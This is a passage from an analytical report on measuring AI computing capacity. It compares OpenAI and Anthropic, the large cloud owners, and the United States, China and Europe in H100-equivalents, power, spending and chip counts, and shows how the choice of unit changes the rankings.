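| Power | 1.9 GW | 1.4 GW | 74% |
| Memory bandwidth | about 6.0 million TB/s | about 4.4 million TB/s | about 74% |
| H100e | 1.74 million | 1.19 million | 68% |
| Cloud spending during 2025 | $16.3 billion | $6.8 billion | 42% |

OpenAI published its own power figure, but Anthropic's comes from a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors. OpenAI had an incentive to make its rival look small, so the true figure could be higher than the memo's 1.4 gigawatts. Anthropic's IT power could also be lower than that if the memo's figure is for facility power. Epoch AI therefore gives Anthropic's power a wide range, from 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts, with a median of 1.377 gigawatts.

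#### From 1.4 gigawatts to 1.19 million H100e

To convert that power into H100e, the analysts had to estimate how much of it went to Trainium2s. New Carlisle, built for Anthropic, had over 600 megawatts in late 2025. A large Amazon site in Mississippi probably served Anthropic too. The analysts therefore assumed that Trainium2s used 52% of Anthropic's power, with a range of 35% to 70%.

As a check, the 1.4 million Trainium2s in Amazon's own count would need about 1.2 gigawatts. If half of Anthropic's 1.4 gigawatts went to Trainium2s, Anthropic was using about 58% of them, a plausible share for the largest outside customer.

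The rest of the fleet consisted of Nvidia GPUs and TPUs. Epoch AI estimates 945 H100e per megawatt for a typical mix of Nvidia chips and 1,009 for TPUs. Since these rates are so close, the model uses their midpoint, 977, and doesn't need to know how many of each Anthropic had. With a small upward adjustment to the Trainium2 rate, the average is:

0.52 × 754 × 1.01 + 0.48 × 977 = about 865 H100e per megawatt

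Multiplying by 1,377 megawatts gives 1.19 million H100e.

The result isn't very sensitive to the Trainium2 share. Raising the share from 20% to 80% lowers the estimate for Anthropic by only 15%, from 1.3 million to 1.11 million H100e. Even with no Trainium2s, Anthropic would have had about 1.35 million, well below OpenAI's 1.74 million. At the estimated average rate, it would have needed about 2 gigawatts to match OpenAI.

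The chip count is more sensitive to Trainium2's share of Anthropic's power, and it is the only unit in the table that could put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI. At 52%, Anthropic had roughly 820,000 Trainium2s, plus another 390,000 chips if the rest of its power ran the same mix of GPUs as OpenAI's. That total of about 1.21 million is slightly above OpenAI's. At 35%, Anthropic's total falls to about 1.08 million, slightly below OpenAI's.

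#### Why spending gives a much larger gap

If both companies' spending grew steadily, Anthropic was spending about $10.8 billion a year at the end of 2025 and OpenAI about $24.5 billion. Epoch AI uses OpenAI's spending to estimate its compute at 1.64 million H100e. At the same price per H100e-hour, Anthropic's spending would have paid for about 720,000 H100e, far below the 1.19 million estimated from its power capacity.

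Epoch AI suggests several explanations: Anthropic's capacity may have grown mostly late in the year, its chips may have been cheaper, its fleet may have been less power-efficient, or the two figures may cover different things.

Lower prices could account for much of the gap. To afford 1.19 million H100e, Anthropic would have had to pay about 40% less per H100e-hour than OpenAI. SemiAnalysis estimates that a TPU7x costs its owner 44% less per hour than a GB200 with similar rated speed. At that cost, a cloud company could give Anthropic a large discount, though it may keep part of the saving as profit.

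Late growth probably contributed as well. New Carlisle grew from about 300,000 H100e in mid-October to 470,000 by December 23. That increase was 14% of Anthropic's estimated year-end capacity, but Anthropic would have paid for it for at most about ten weeks in 2025. OpenAI's capacity at Abilene also grew, from about 130,000 H100e in late September to 250,000 in late December, but that increase was only 7% of OpenAI's total.

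Power efficiency explains little. The median estimates imply 865 H100e per megawatt for Anthropic and about 890 for OpenAI, a difference of 3%.

A known accounting difference makes the gap harder to explain. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Anthropic's models, and Anthropic pays for the computing this requires, which made up roughly 10% of its total compute spending. OpenAI didn't pay for the chips Microsoft used to sell access to OpenAI's models. Excluding this part of Anthropic's spending would lower it from 42% of OpenAI's to about 38%.

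The same difference affects the H100e comparison. Including Microsoft's chips could raise OpenAI's total by up to 25%, which would put Anthropic's total at 55% of OpenAI's instead of 68%. This changes the ratio more than converting megawatts to H100e does.

Mixing estimation methods can also distort the comparison. For the end of 2024, Epoch AI has only a spending-based estimate for Anthropic, 209,000 H100e. That is 54% of the power-based estimate for OpenAI (384,000) but 41% of the spending-based one (506,000). The second comparison is more consistent because an error in the assumed rental price would affect both estimates.

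### The largest owners

Epoch AI credits rented chips to the cloud company that owns them, so OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly all their chips, don't appear in rankings of owners. An owner's total can therefore be much larger than what its own AI lab uses. For example, Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind used 1.58 million H100e at the end of 2025. That was 46% of what Google had running and slightly less than OpenAI used.

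The five largest US cloud and internet companies owned 71% of the world's H100e at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. But they accounted for just over half of Nvidia's data center revenue in the quarter ending in January 2026. Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainiums explain much of the difference, because they add computing capacity without adding to Nvidia's revenue.

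The next table compares these five companies and xAI in several units. Google's total includes 3.73 million H100e from TPUs and 1.23 million from Nvidia chips, and Meta's includes 1.84 million from Nvidia chips and 460,000 from AMD chips. The H100e totals for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle are Epoch AI estimates reported by longform.social. Microsoft relies mostly on Nvidia chips. Amazon's total includes 1.4 million Trainium2 chips.

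The other columns are rough conversions of these totals, based on the assumption that each of the five large companies bought four Hopper GPUs for every three Blackwells, the ratio Nvidia reported shipping outside China through October 2025. With that mix, an average Nvidia GPU equals about 1.6 H100e and has a thermal design power of about 910 watts. At $20,000 per Hopper and $35,000 per Blackwell, the average GPU costs about $26,000. The conversions for xAI use the known mix of GPUs at its two Colossus sites.

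| Owner, end of 2025 | Chips (millions) | H100e (millions) | Memory bandwidth (millions of H100-equivalents) | Chip TDP (GW) | Purchase cost of chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 4.8 | 5.0 | 4–5 | 2.8 | $45 billion |
| Microsoft | 2.2 | 3.5 | 3.4–4.0 | 2.0 | $57 billion |
| Amazon | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.8–3.0 | 1.6 | $32 billion |
| Meta | 1.5 | 2.3 | 2.4–2.7 | 1.3 | $35 billion |
| Oracle | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.0–1.2 | 0.6 | $17 billion |
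| xAI | 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.5–0.6 | 0.3 | $9 billion |

Oracle is fifth and xAI sixth in every column, and the gaps are large enough that better data probably wouldn't change their ranks. Google and Microsoft are the top two in every column except chip count, where Amazon's many small Trainium2s put it slightly ahead of Microsoft. Amazon is third and Meta fourth by H100e, bandwidth and TDP, but Meta has spent more on chips.

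These rankings are from the end of 2025, and some may have changed since. The two Colossus sites now have about 1.75 million H100e, more than Oracle's entire fleet had at the end of 2025. Oracle has since added about 770,000 H100e at Abilene alone, so the two owners could now have similar totals.

#### Does the number format change the order?

Using 16-bit ratings instead of 8-bit ones makes almost no difference, because nearly all of these owners' chips are rated about twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16. This assumes that a TPU's 8-bit rating can be for integer operations.

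Rating chips by their FP8 speed would narrow Google's lead, because TPUs older than the TPU7x gain no speed from FP8. Google's TPU capacity grew by about 2.8 million H100e in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Google received roughly 2 million TPUs that year, so the average new TPU was worth about 1.4 H100e. If the new chips were all either v6es (0.93 H100e each) or TPU7xs (2.33 each), about a third were TPU7xs. On that assumption, Google would have about 3.9 million H100e by FP8 ratings, compared with Microsoft's 3.5 million.

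Microsoft would probably take the lead at 4 bits. Its Blackwell GPUs run two or three times as fast in FP4 as in FP8, while no TPU sold in 2025 had an FP4 mode. Assuming the same mix of Nvidia chips as above, Microsoft would have about 6.4 million H100e and Google about 6.0 million, but that gap is too small to be sure of the order.

Google's lead by memory bandwidth is also uncertain. The v6e has nearly as much 8-bit arithmetic as an H100 but only about half the bandwidth, so Google's total bandwidth depends on how many of its TPUs are v6es.

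### Why money is a poor common unit

Microsoft spent more on chips than Google but had less computing capacity, because Google designs its own chips and gets them for much less. An H100 sold for more than $20,000, while Amazon pays about $4,000 for a Trainium2, which has two-thirds of the H100's rated speed.

Google's TPUs cost even less relative to their speed. Epoch AI estimates that Google spent $12 billion to $13 billion on TPUs in 2025, or about $6,250 per chip.

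| Chip | Price per chip | H100e per chip | Price per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPUs bought in 2025, average | about $6,250 | 1.4 | about $4,500 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | about $4,000 | 0.66 | about $6,100 |
| Nvidia GB200 | at least $33,000 | 2.53 | at least $13,000 |
| Nvidia H100 | over $20,000 | 1.00 | over $20,000 |

Nvidia's prices include its profit and chip design costs, while Amazon's $4,000 figure leaves out its own engineering costs, so the true difference is somewhat smaller than the table suggests. Even so, dividing Amazon's $5.6 billion of Trainium2 purchases by the price of an H100 would give 280,000 H100s, when the chips provide about 920,000 H100e.

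Two companies can also pay different prices for the same chip. SemiAnalysis reports that the largest cloud companies pay about 5% to 10% less for Nvidia servers than smaller ones. To correct for this, Epoch AI calculates how many more chips a large company gets per dollar than the average price would imply:

(1 − h × d) ÷ (1 − d)

Here *h* is the large companies' share of the market and *d* is their discount. If they have half the market and get a 10% discount, the result is 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06. Ignoring the discount would understate a large company's chip count by about 5%, which is a small error compared with treating a dollar spent on TPUs as equal to a dollar spent on Nvidia chips.

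Spending is a better measure of compute for companies that rent Nvidia chips at about the same time. In SemiAnalysis' August 2025 survey, an H100 rented for $1.30 an hour and a GB200 for $3.30, which is also $1.30 per H100e-hour. The H200 and GB300 cost about $1.60 per H100e-hour. The relative spending of two such companies would therefore be a reasonable guide to their relative computing capacity.

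#### What the spending pays for

Company-wide capital expenditure gives another ranking. Amazon spent the most in 2025 but ranked third by H100e. A large minority of its spending went to warehouses and other retail infrastructure. Microsoft spent about $110 billion, Google $90 billion, Meta $72 billion and Oracle $35 billion. Most of Oracle's spending went to computing equipment because it leases its data centers, while the other companies' totals include more land and buildings.

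Google is set to pass Microsoft in capital spending in 2026. Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) lists the companies' July forecasts as $220 billion for Amazon, $195 billion to $205 billion for Google, $175 billion for Microsoft and $130 billion to $145 billion for Meta. These totals alone can't show whether Google's lead in H100e will grow, because they don't separate spending on TPUs from spending on Nvidia chips or buildings.

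The chip purchase costs in the owners' table also leave out much of the cost of a working system. Nvidia's data center revenue includes networking, but the $12 billion to $13 billion for TPUs covers only the chips. Epoch AI thinks Google's total spending on TPU data centers was several times higher. Microsoft therefore ranks first by chip cost but may not have spent the most on AI computing overall.

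Even the reported price of a purchase can be hard to interpret. The Financial Times reported that Oracle would spend $40 billion on 400,000 GB200s for Abilene, or $100,000 per GPU. According to Epoch AI, GB200 racks usually cost less than $50,000 per GPU, including networking. The $40 billion may have covered a larger expansion or other equipment. Dividing $40 billion by the usual price would give more than 800,000 GPUs, over twice the reported number.

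Ranking sites by estimated cost can also give the same order as ranking them by power. Epoch AI estimates the capital cost of New Carlisle at $39.3 billion and Abilene at $31.2 billion, which is $37.9 billion per gigawatt of IT power in both cases. Anthropic's Lake Mariner site, which uses TPUs, costs almost the same per gigawatt, at $8.0 billion for 210 megawatts. The estimates apparently apply one cost per gigawatt to every site, whatever its chips cost. The chips alone would cost about $5 billion at New Carlisle and at least $13 billion at Abilene, so ranking by chip cost would put Abilene above New Carlisle.

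## How the unit changes the ranking of countries

The United States leads China on almost every measure of computing capacity, but its lead ranges from less than 2:1 to about 15:1. China comes first on one well-known measure, the speed of the fastest publicly listed supercomputer.

| Measure | Date | United States | China | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest listed supercomputer, measured at FP64 | November 2026 | 1.8 exaflops | 2.2 exaflops | Machines whose owners submit results |
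| Number of listed supercomputers | June 2026 | 162 | 30 | The same list |
| Data center electricity | 2024 | 45% of world total | 25% | All computing, not just AI |
| AI chips | End of 2025 | 14.3 million | 4.6 million | Chips of every speed |
| AI supercomputer performance | 2025 | about 75% | about 15% | About 500 known systems, by location |
| H100e | End of 2025 | about 78% | just over 5% | Leading AI chips, by owner |

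Some of these differences come from the unit and others from what each source counts.

### Supercomputers at 64 bits

The TOP500 list ranks supercomputers twice a year by how fast they solve a large system of linear equations in 64-bit arithmetic. In June 2026, the new Chinese machine LineShine took first place with 2.198 exaflops, ahead of the American El Capitan with 1.809, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026). TOP500 (2026) reports that the top ten did not change in November.

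LineShine leads because it reached 80% of its FP64 peak in the test, while El Capitan reached only 64%. El Capitan has the higher peak, at 2.82 exaflops to LineShine's 2.74.

The order also reverses when the machines can use shorter numbers. On a mixed-precision version of the test, El Capitan reached 16.7 exaflops and LineShine 7.9, which put LineShine fourth behind three US machines. The mixed-precision result was 3.6 times the 64-bit result for LineShine and 24 times for a Japanese system with Nvidia B200s.

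Dongarra (2026) lists LineShine's peak speed in several formats, so it can be converted into H100s:

| Format | LineShine's peak | Equivalent number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 2.7 exaflops | about 40,000 |
| FP16 | 11 exaflops | about 11,000 |
| INT8 | 40.2 exaflops | about 20,000 |

El Capitan has about 44,000 H100e at 8-bit precision, more than twice as many as LineShine. Both are much smaller than the largest AI sites, such as Colossus 2, which has 1.475 million H100e but isn't in the TOP500's top ten.

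Entering the TOP500 list is voluntary, and the list doesn't cover the whole supercomputer market, according to The Next Platform (2025). A single submission can change a country's share several-fold. China's listed machines had about 2% of the list's total performance in June 2025, and a year later one Chinese machine, LineShine, had 12% by itself. By number of systems, China is only fourth, behind the United States, Japan and Germany, according to Institute of Physics Belgrade's *TOP500 June 2026* (2026).

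### China's official exaflops

Chinese officials publish a national total for "intelligent computing", which roughly means computing for AI. The industry ministry put it at 1,590 exaflops for 2025, according to Xinhua's *China home to over 6,000 AI firms in 2025* (2026). Converting that total into H100-equivalents requires knowing its number format:

| Assumed format | H100's rating (trillion operations per second) | China's total in H100e |
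|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 67 | 23.7 million |
| Dense 16-bit | 989.5 | 1.61 million |
| Dense 8-bit, or sparse 16-bit | 1,979 | 803,000 |
| Sparse 8-bit | 3,958 | 402,000 |

The highest result is almost 60 times the lowest. FP32 is implausible because it would give China alone more than the roughly 20 million H100e that Epoch AI estimates for the whole world. Dense 16-bit is the most likely reading. The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) gives the total for March 2026 as 1.88 million petaflops and labels it FP16. That matches the 1,882 exaflops a vice minister announced, according to Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026).

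If the whole series uses dense FP16 ratings, China had about 1.6 million H100e at the end of 2025 and 1.9 million in March 2026. The Digital China Summit (2026) figure of 2,185 exaflops for June would be 2.2 million H100e. An unsigned repost, 0dev's *China's Intelligent Computing Capacity Reaches 2.45 Million PFLOPS*, gives an FP16 total for July that would mean a 12% rise in about a month, so the June figure seems safer to use.

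Older official figures probably used a different number format. The industry ministry's total for the end of 2024 was 280 exaflops, including 90 of intelligent computing, according to the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025). Going from 90 to 1,590 would be an 18-fold increase in one year. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) gives the national target for 2025 as 300 exaflops at FP32, and the 280 exaflops look like progress toward that target.

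At dense FP16, 90 exaflops would equal only 91,000 H100s, which is fewer than the number of H800s Chinese companies had bought by late 2023. This suggests that the figure uses a different format. An A100's FP16 rating is 16 times its ordinary FP32 rating, so changing the format could explain much of the apparent growth. The exact share depends on the mix of chips. LineShine, for example, is only twice as fast at FP16 as at FP32.

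Older totals included ordinary servers. A Chinese index for 2021, translated in CSET's *China Compute Index 2022*, put China's computing power at 202 exaflops, or 33% of the world's total. It drew on shipments of 19.6 million general-purpose servers and 500,000 AI servers over six years. The 33% can't be compared with China's 5% share of H100e, because most of those servers contained no AI chips.

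The official report for 2025 ranks China second in the world in intelligent computing, according to CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). The FP16 conversion gives China 1.6 million H100e, about 8% of Epoch AI's world total, which is consistent with second place.

### Owners, locations and users

The 8% is higher than the "just over 5%" that Epoch AI estimates for Chinese companies at the same date, probably mostly because Epoch's share leaves out smuggled chips, chips that Chinese companies rent abroad and chips from the smaller Chinese makers.

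*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in the China technology newsletter ChinaTalk, tries to count all of these. It adds up sales estimates and company reports for legal imports and domestic chips, and uses Monte Carlo models for chips that Chinese companies smuggled in during 2025 or rent remotely.

| Source of compute | Chips | H100e | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 1.97 million | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
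| Chinese-made chips | 2.45 million | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Smuggled chips | about 380,000 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Rented abroad | – | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | – | about 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

Even when measured only in H100e, China's share of the world's compute can more than double depending on which chips are counted. Legal imports and Huawei's chips come to 1.16 million H100e, just under 6% of the world's 20 million and close to the share Epoch gives. Adding chips from smaller Chinese makers raises the share to 7%, then smuggled chips raise it to 9% and rented chips to 14%.

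The amount of smuggled compute is especially uncertain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates 660,000 H100e through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This combines an estimate of about 530,000, based on alleged diversions with an allowance for undetected cases, and one of about 700,000, based on the number of Chinese resellers and their typical sales. The combined figure is higher than ChinaTalk's partly because Epoch AI thinks more of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells.

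*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, SemiAnalysis, 2026) reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. If that is IT power, it equals about 1.0 million H100e for a fleet of H100s and 1.8 million for GB200s. If it is only the chips' thermal design power, the range rises to 2.1–3.2 million. What the power figure covers therefore affects the estimate about as much as the chip model does. The 1.5 gigawatts may also include chips that arrived in 2026.

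Rented chips are hard to assign to any country. For example, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, uses an Oracle cluster in Johor, Malaysia. The cluster counts as American by owner, Malaysian by location and Chinese by user. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts Chinese rentals at between 670,000 and 9 million H100e. The upper figure includes everything available to rent, so it is a ceiling, not a realistic estimate.

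The US share of the world's AI compute is similar whether measured by ownership or by location. The five largest US owners hold 71% of the world's H100e, and adding CoreWeave and xAI brings the total to about 78%. By location, IFP puts the US share at roughly 75%.

The 2025 supercomputer dataset by Pilz and colleagues also gives the United States about 75%, but China about 15%. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank newsletter, reports the same shares, citing Epoch AI. China's share is three times as high as in the ownership data, but little of this difference comes from the unit. The dataset covers only systems that researchers could identify, which probably leaves out much of the US companies' private fleets. It also ends in early 2025, and Epoch AI finds that China's share has fallen over time.

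### What changes when only the unit changes

The next table measures the same chips in different units to isolate the effect of the unit. It compares the five largest US owners with ChinaTalk's count of China's legal imports and Chinese-made chips, excluding smuggled and rented ones. China's memory bandwidth is a minimum because it includes only H20s, H800s and Ascend 910Cs.

| Unit | Five US companies | China | US lead |
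|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 11.6 million | 4.4 million | 2.6 times |
| Memory bandwidth, in H100-equivalents | 13.6–15.9 million | at least 2.5 million | at most 5–6 times |
| H100e at 8 bits | 14.3 million | 1.4 million | 10 times |

Counting chips instead of operations per second shrinks the US lead by a factor of four, because the average chip in the US group provides about 1.2 H100e and the average chip in the Chinese group provides 0.31. A third of the chips in the Chinese group are H20s, which are far stronger in memory bandwidth than in arithmetic. China is therefore much closer to the United States in capacity for generating text than for training.

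*Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, projected a similar ratio of chips, with 14.3 million in the United States and 4.6 million in China by the end of 2025. The paper notes that this threefold lead in chips means an even larger gap in computing power.

Using 4-bit ratings would widen the lead further, as in IFP's estimate for 2026 production, because US companies have far more Blackwell chips.

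The unit also affects how quickly China appears to be catching up. Epoch AI projects that if Huawei relies on Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, Nvidia's lead in usable memory will fall from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte will grow from nearly threefold to ninefold. Multiplying the two gives the lead in operations per second, which will fall only from about 200-fold to 100-fold.

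The US lead is smallest when countries are compared by data center electricity use. The IEA put the US share at 45% in 2024, China's at 25% and Europe's at 15%. Applied to the 2025 world average of 55 gigawatts, those shares would be about 25 gigawatts for the United States and 14 for China. Most of this power goes to ordinary servers, so it is a poor measure of AI compute.

Power capacity and average draw are also easy to confuse when comparing countries. According to CCPIT's summary, China has more than 13.73 million data center racks. If these are Chinese standard racks of 2.5 kilowatts, they could power about 34 gigawatts of equipment. Comparing that capacity with the 25 gigawatts that US data centers draw on average would wrongly put China first.

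### Huawei's Horinger site and Colossus 2

China can have more power capacity than its H100e total suggests. For example, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia at 170 megawatts of IT power and 81,000 H100e, or about 480 H100e per megawatt.

| | Huawei Horinger | Colossus 2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT power | 170 MW | 1,246 MW | 7.3 |
| H100e | 81,000 | 1,475,000 | 18 |
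| H100e per megawatt | 480 | 1,180 | 2.5 |

Colossus 2 is about 7 times as large as Horinger by power and 18 times as large by computing capacity. The ratios differ because Horinger's chips, mostly Ascend 910Cs, provide less computing capacity per watt than Colossus 2's Nvidia Blackwells. With GB200s, Horinger's 170 megawatts would support about 206,000 H100e. Horinger would need 3.1 gigawatts to match Colossus 2's computing capacity with its present chips.

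*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) found a 14-fold difference in computing capacity between the sites. The ratio here is larger because Epoch AI raised its estimate for Colossus 2 later that month.

The estimate for Horinger began with satellite images. One zone of the campus had very little cooling equipment, so the analysts assumed its buildings held no powerful AI chips. The cooling equipment on the four remaining buildings could support 286 megawatts of IT power. Epoch AI multiplies such figures by the 76% of racks reportedly in use in the area, which gives about 216 megawatts. Three of the four buildings appeared to be running, based partly on moving fans and, at one building, what looked like water vapor above the cooling towers.

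The analysts then identified which chips Huawei was selling four months before each building opened. That gave about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, which works out to roughly 1,500 watts of IT power per chip. A GB200 needs about 40% more power but is more than three times as fast at 8-bit precision.

The 90% range for Horinger's computing capacity is 36,000 to 141,000 H100e. Colossus 2 would have about ten times as much even if Horinger were at the top of that range. Horinger is still one of the largest AI sites in China. Cottier and Bye found only two others that were likely to match or slightly exceed it.

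Horinger's H100e per megawatt may fall as it gets newer chips. Epoch AI expects another building to open in early 2028 with about 76,000 Ascend 950DTs, adding 135 megawatts but only 37,000 H100e, or about 270 H100e per megawatt. The same chips would equal about 90,000 H100s by memory bandwidth, so the building looks much more useful for inference than it does when measured in H100e.

### Estimating China's compute from demand

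Instead of counting chips, an analyst can estimate how much computing a country's AI services need. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* is also the title of a companion article that does this. Its author estimated the work that chatbots, business software, recommendation systems, surveillance and other uses require, and then added training:

- Inference: 237,000 H100e running continuously ÷ 55% average use = about 431,000
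- Training: 298 million H100e-hours a year ÷ 2,336 hours per chip = about 128,000
- Minimum number of installed chips: about 558,000 H100e

The figure of 2,336 hours assumes that training clusters run for four months a year at 80% utilization. The estimate also assumes that only 20% of China's whole fleet is in use, because many chips are in transit, newly installed or in reserve. Dividing 558,000 by 20% gives 2.8 million H100e, which matches the count of chips. The result would be 1.9 million at 30% and 5.6 million at 10%.

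Although the two articles' authors worked independently, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because an assumed utilization rate with a threefold range determines the answer. Both authors stress how uncertain their results are.

The last step also seems to count some idle time twice. ChinaTalk defines the 20% as the share of all purchased chips in use at a given moment, but the 558,000 already includes idle inference chips and training chips that are unused for most of the year. The average number of chips at work is 237,000 H100e for inference and about 34,000 for training. Dividing their sum by 20% gives roughly 1.4 million H100e, half the published result.

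The estimate is still useful for showing that a fleet can do far less work than its peak capacity allows. If China has 2.8 million H100e and these workloads are about right, only about 10% of the fleet is working at any moment. The working chips also run well below their rated speed. ChinaTalk assumes about 0.8 million tokens per H100e-hour for business use, or 220 a second. At that rate, a model that uses 37 billion parameters per token, like DeepSeek-V3, would need about 16 trillion operations per second, less than 1% of an H100's 8-bit rating.

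An H100e is therefore a rated speed in the article that counts chips, but the typical output of an H100 in the article that estimates demand. If Chinese chips achieve a smaller share of their rated speed than H100s do, China would need more rated H100e to do the same work.

### Do ratings flatter Chinese chips?

Analysts disagree about whether H100-equivalents make China look stronger or weaker than it is. The main argument that they overstate China's capacity is about software. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable. It predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them. ChinaTalk considers it an open question whether Chinese chips deliver their promised speeds.

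The earlier training comparisons put the 910C at 0.3 to 0.6 H100s, below its rated value of almost 0.8. Applying the same discount to every Chinese-made chip would cut ChinaTalk's 904,000 H100e to between 350,000 and 700,000. The total inside China, including smuggled chips, would fall from 1.8 million to between 1.3 and 1.6 million. This reduction is substantial but smaller than the effect of including or excluding chips rented abroad.

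Other analysts think judging China chip by chip misses its strengths. In *Do Not Underestimate Jensen Huang’s Judgment*, Liao argues that Huawei can make up for weaker chips with larger groups of linked chips, more shared memory and optical networks. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* makes this case for a system that links five times as many chips as Nvidia's rack, although each Huawei chip has a third of a Blackwell's performance. Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Huawei's newer clusters connect 15,488 chips and reach up to 120 exaflops.

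Linking chips can help them run closer to their rated speed, but it doesn't add rated capacity, and national totals already include the linked chips.

The second argument is that China has plenty of electricity. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rates China as the leader in energy and the G7 countries and their partners as dominant in chips and cloud infrastructure. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) suggests that China's power construction could help it narrow the gap in AI.

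Cheap electricity makes inefficient chips easier to tolerate. The CloudMatrix system uses about four times as much power as Nvidia's rack, but Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* reports that electricity in some Chinese regions had fallen to $56 per megawatt-hour in 2025. At that price, powering one H100e continuously for a year would cost about $1,000 at Horinger and $400 at Colossus 2, excluding cooling. The $600 annual difference is small compared with the $13,000 or more that Nvidia charges per H100e for a GB200.

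But extra power only adds computing capacity if there are chips to use it. The 1.5 million AI chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026 would need roughly 2 to 3 gigawatts of IT power, a fraction of what Chinese data centers already draw. Shilov reports that Huawei has put off selling its chips worldwide because it can't meet demand in China. Chip supply, rather than electricity, therefore seems to limit China's total for now. Measuring that total in gigawatts would count power that China can't yet fully use for AI.

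Access to foreign chips could change China's place in the ranking faster than improvements in Chinese chips would. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian news report, summarizes an IFP study that puts the compute available to China at 4.6 million H100e in October 2026 and 8.8 million in 2027. About 65% of the 2027 total would come from US-designed chips. Compute rented abroad would grow from 1 million to 2.8 million H100e, none of which would appear in a count of chips inside China.

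### Europe and planned gigawatts

Europe's position depends on the unit even more than China's. Europe had about 154 of the TOP500 systems in June 2026, nearly as many as the United States and five times as many as China. In MUFG's chart of AI computing power, the EU has less than 5%, at most a third of China's share. Many of Europe's listed machines serve research institutes and universities, while the largest AI fleets belong to US companies that mostly don't submit results to the TOP500.

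The United Kingdom could rank much higher by planned gigawatts than by installed compute. The IET reports 50 gigawatts for proposed British data centers. If that figure is facility power and the sites all used GB200s, they would hold between 43 and 50 million H100e, more than twice the world's total at the end of 2025. Yet in MUFG's chart, all countries outside the United States, China and the EU together have about 5% of today's AI computing power, so the UK has at most that share.

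Many of the British proposals may never be built, and some of the sites would run ordinary servers. A fair ranking by planned power would have to apply the same cutoff to every country, such as a signed grid connection or the start of construction.

If fully built, the Horinger campus could rank above Colossus 2 by power but below it by computing capacity. One report suggests that Horinger could eventually have as many as 50 buildings. If each matched the average of its first four AI buildings, the campus would have 2.7 gigawatts of IT power, more than twice as much as Colossus 2 has now. With the same Huawei chips, it would have about 1.3 million H100e, less than Colossus 2.
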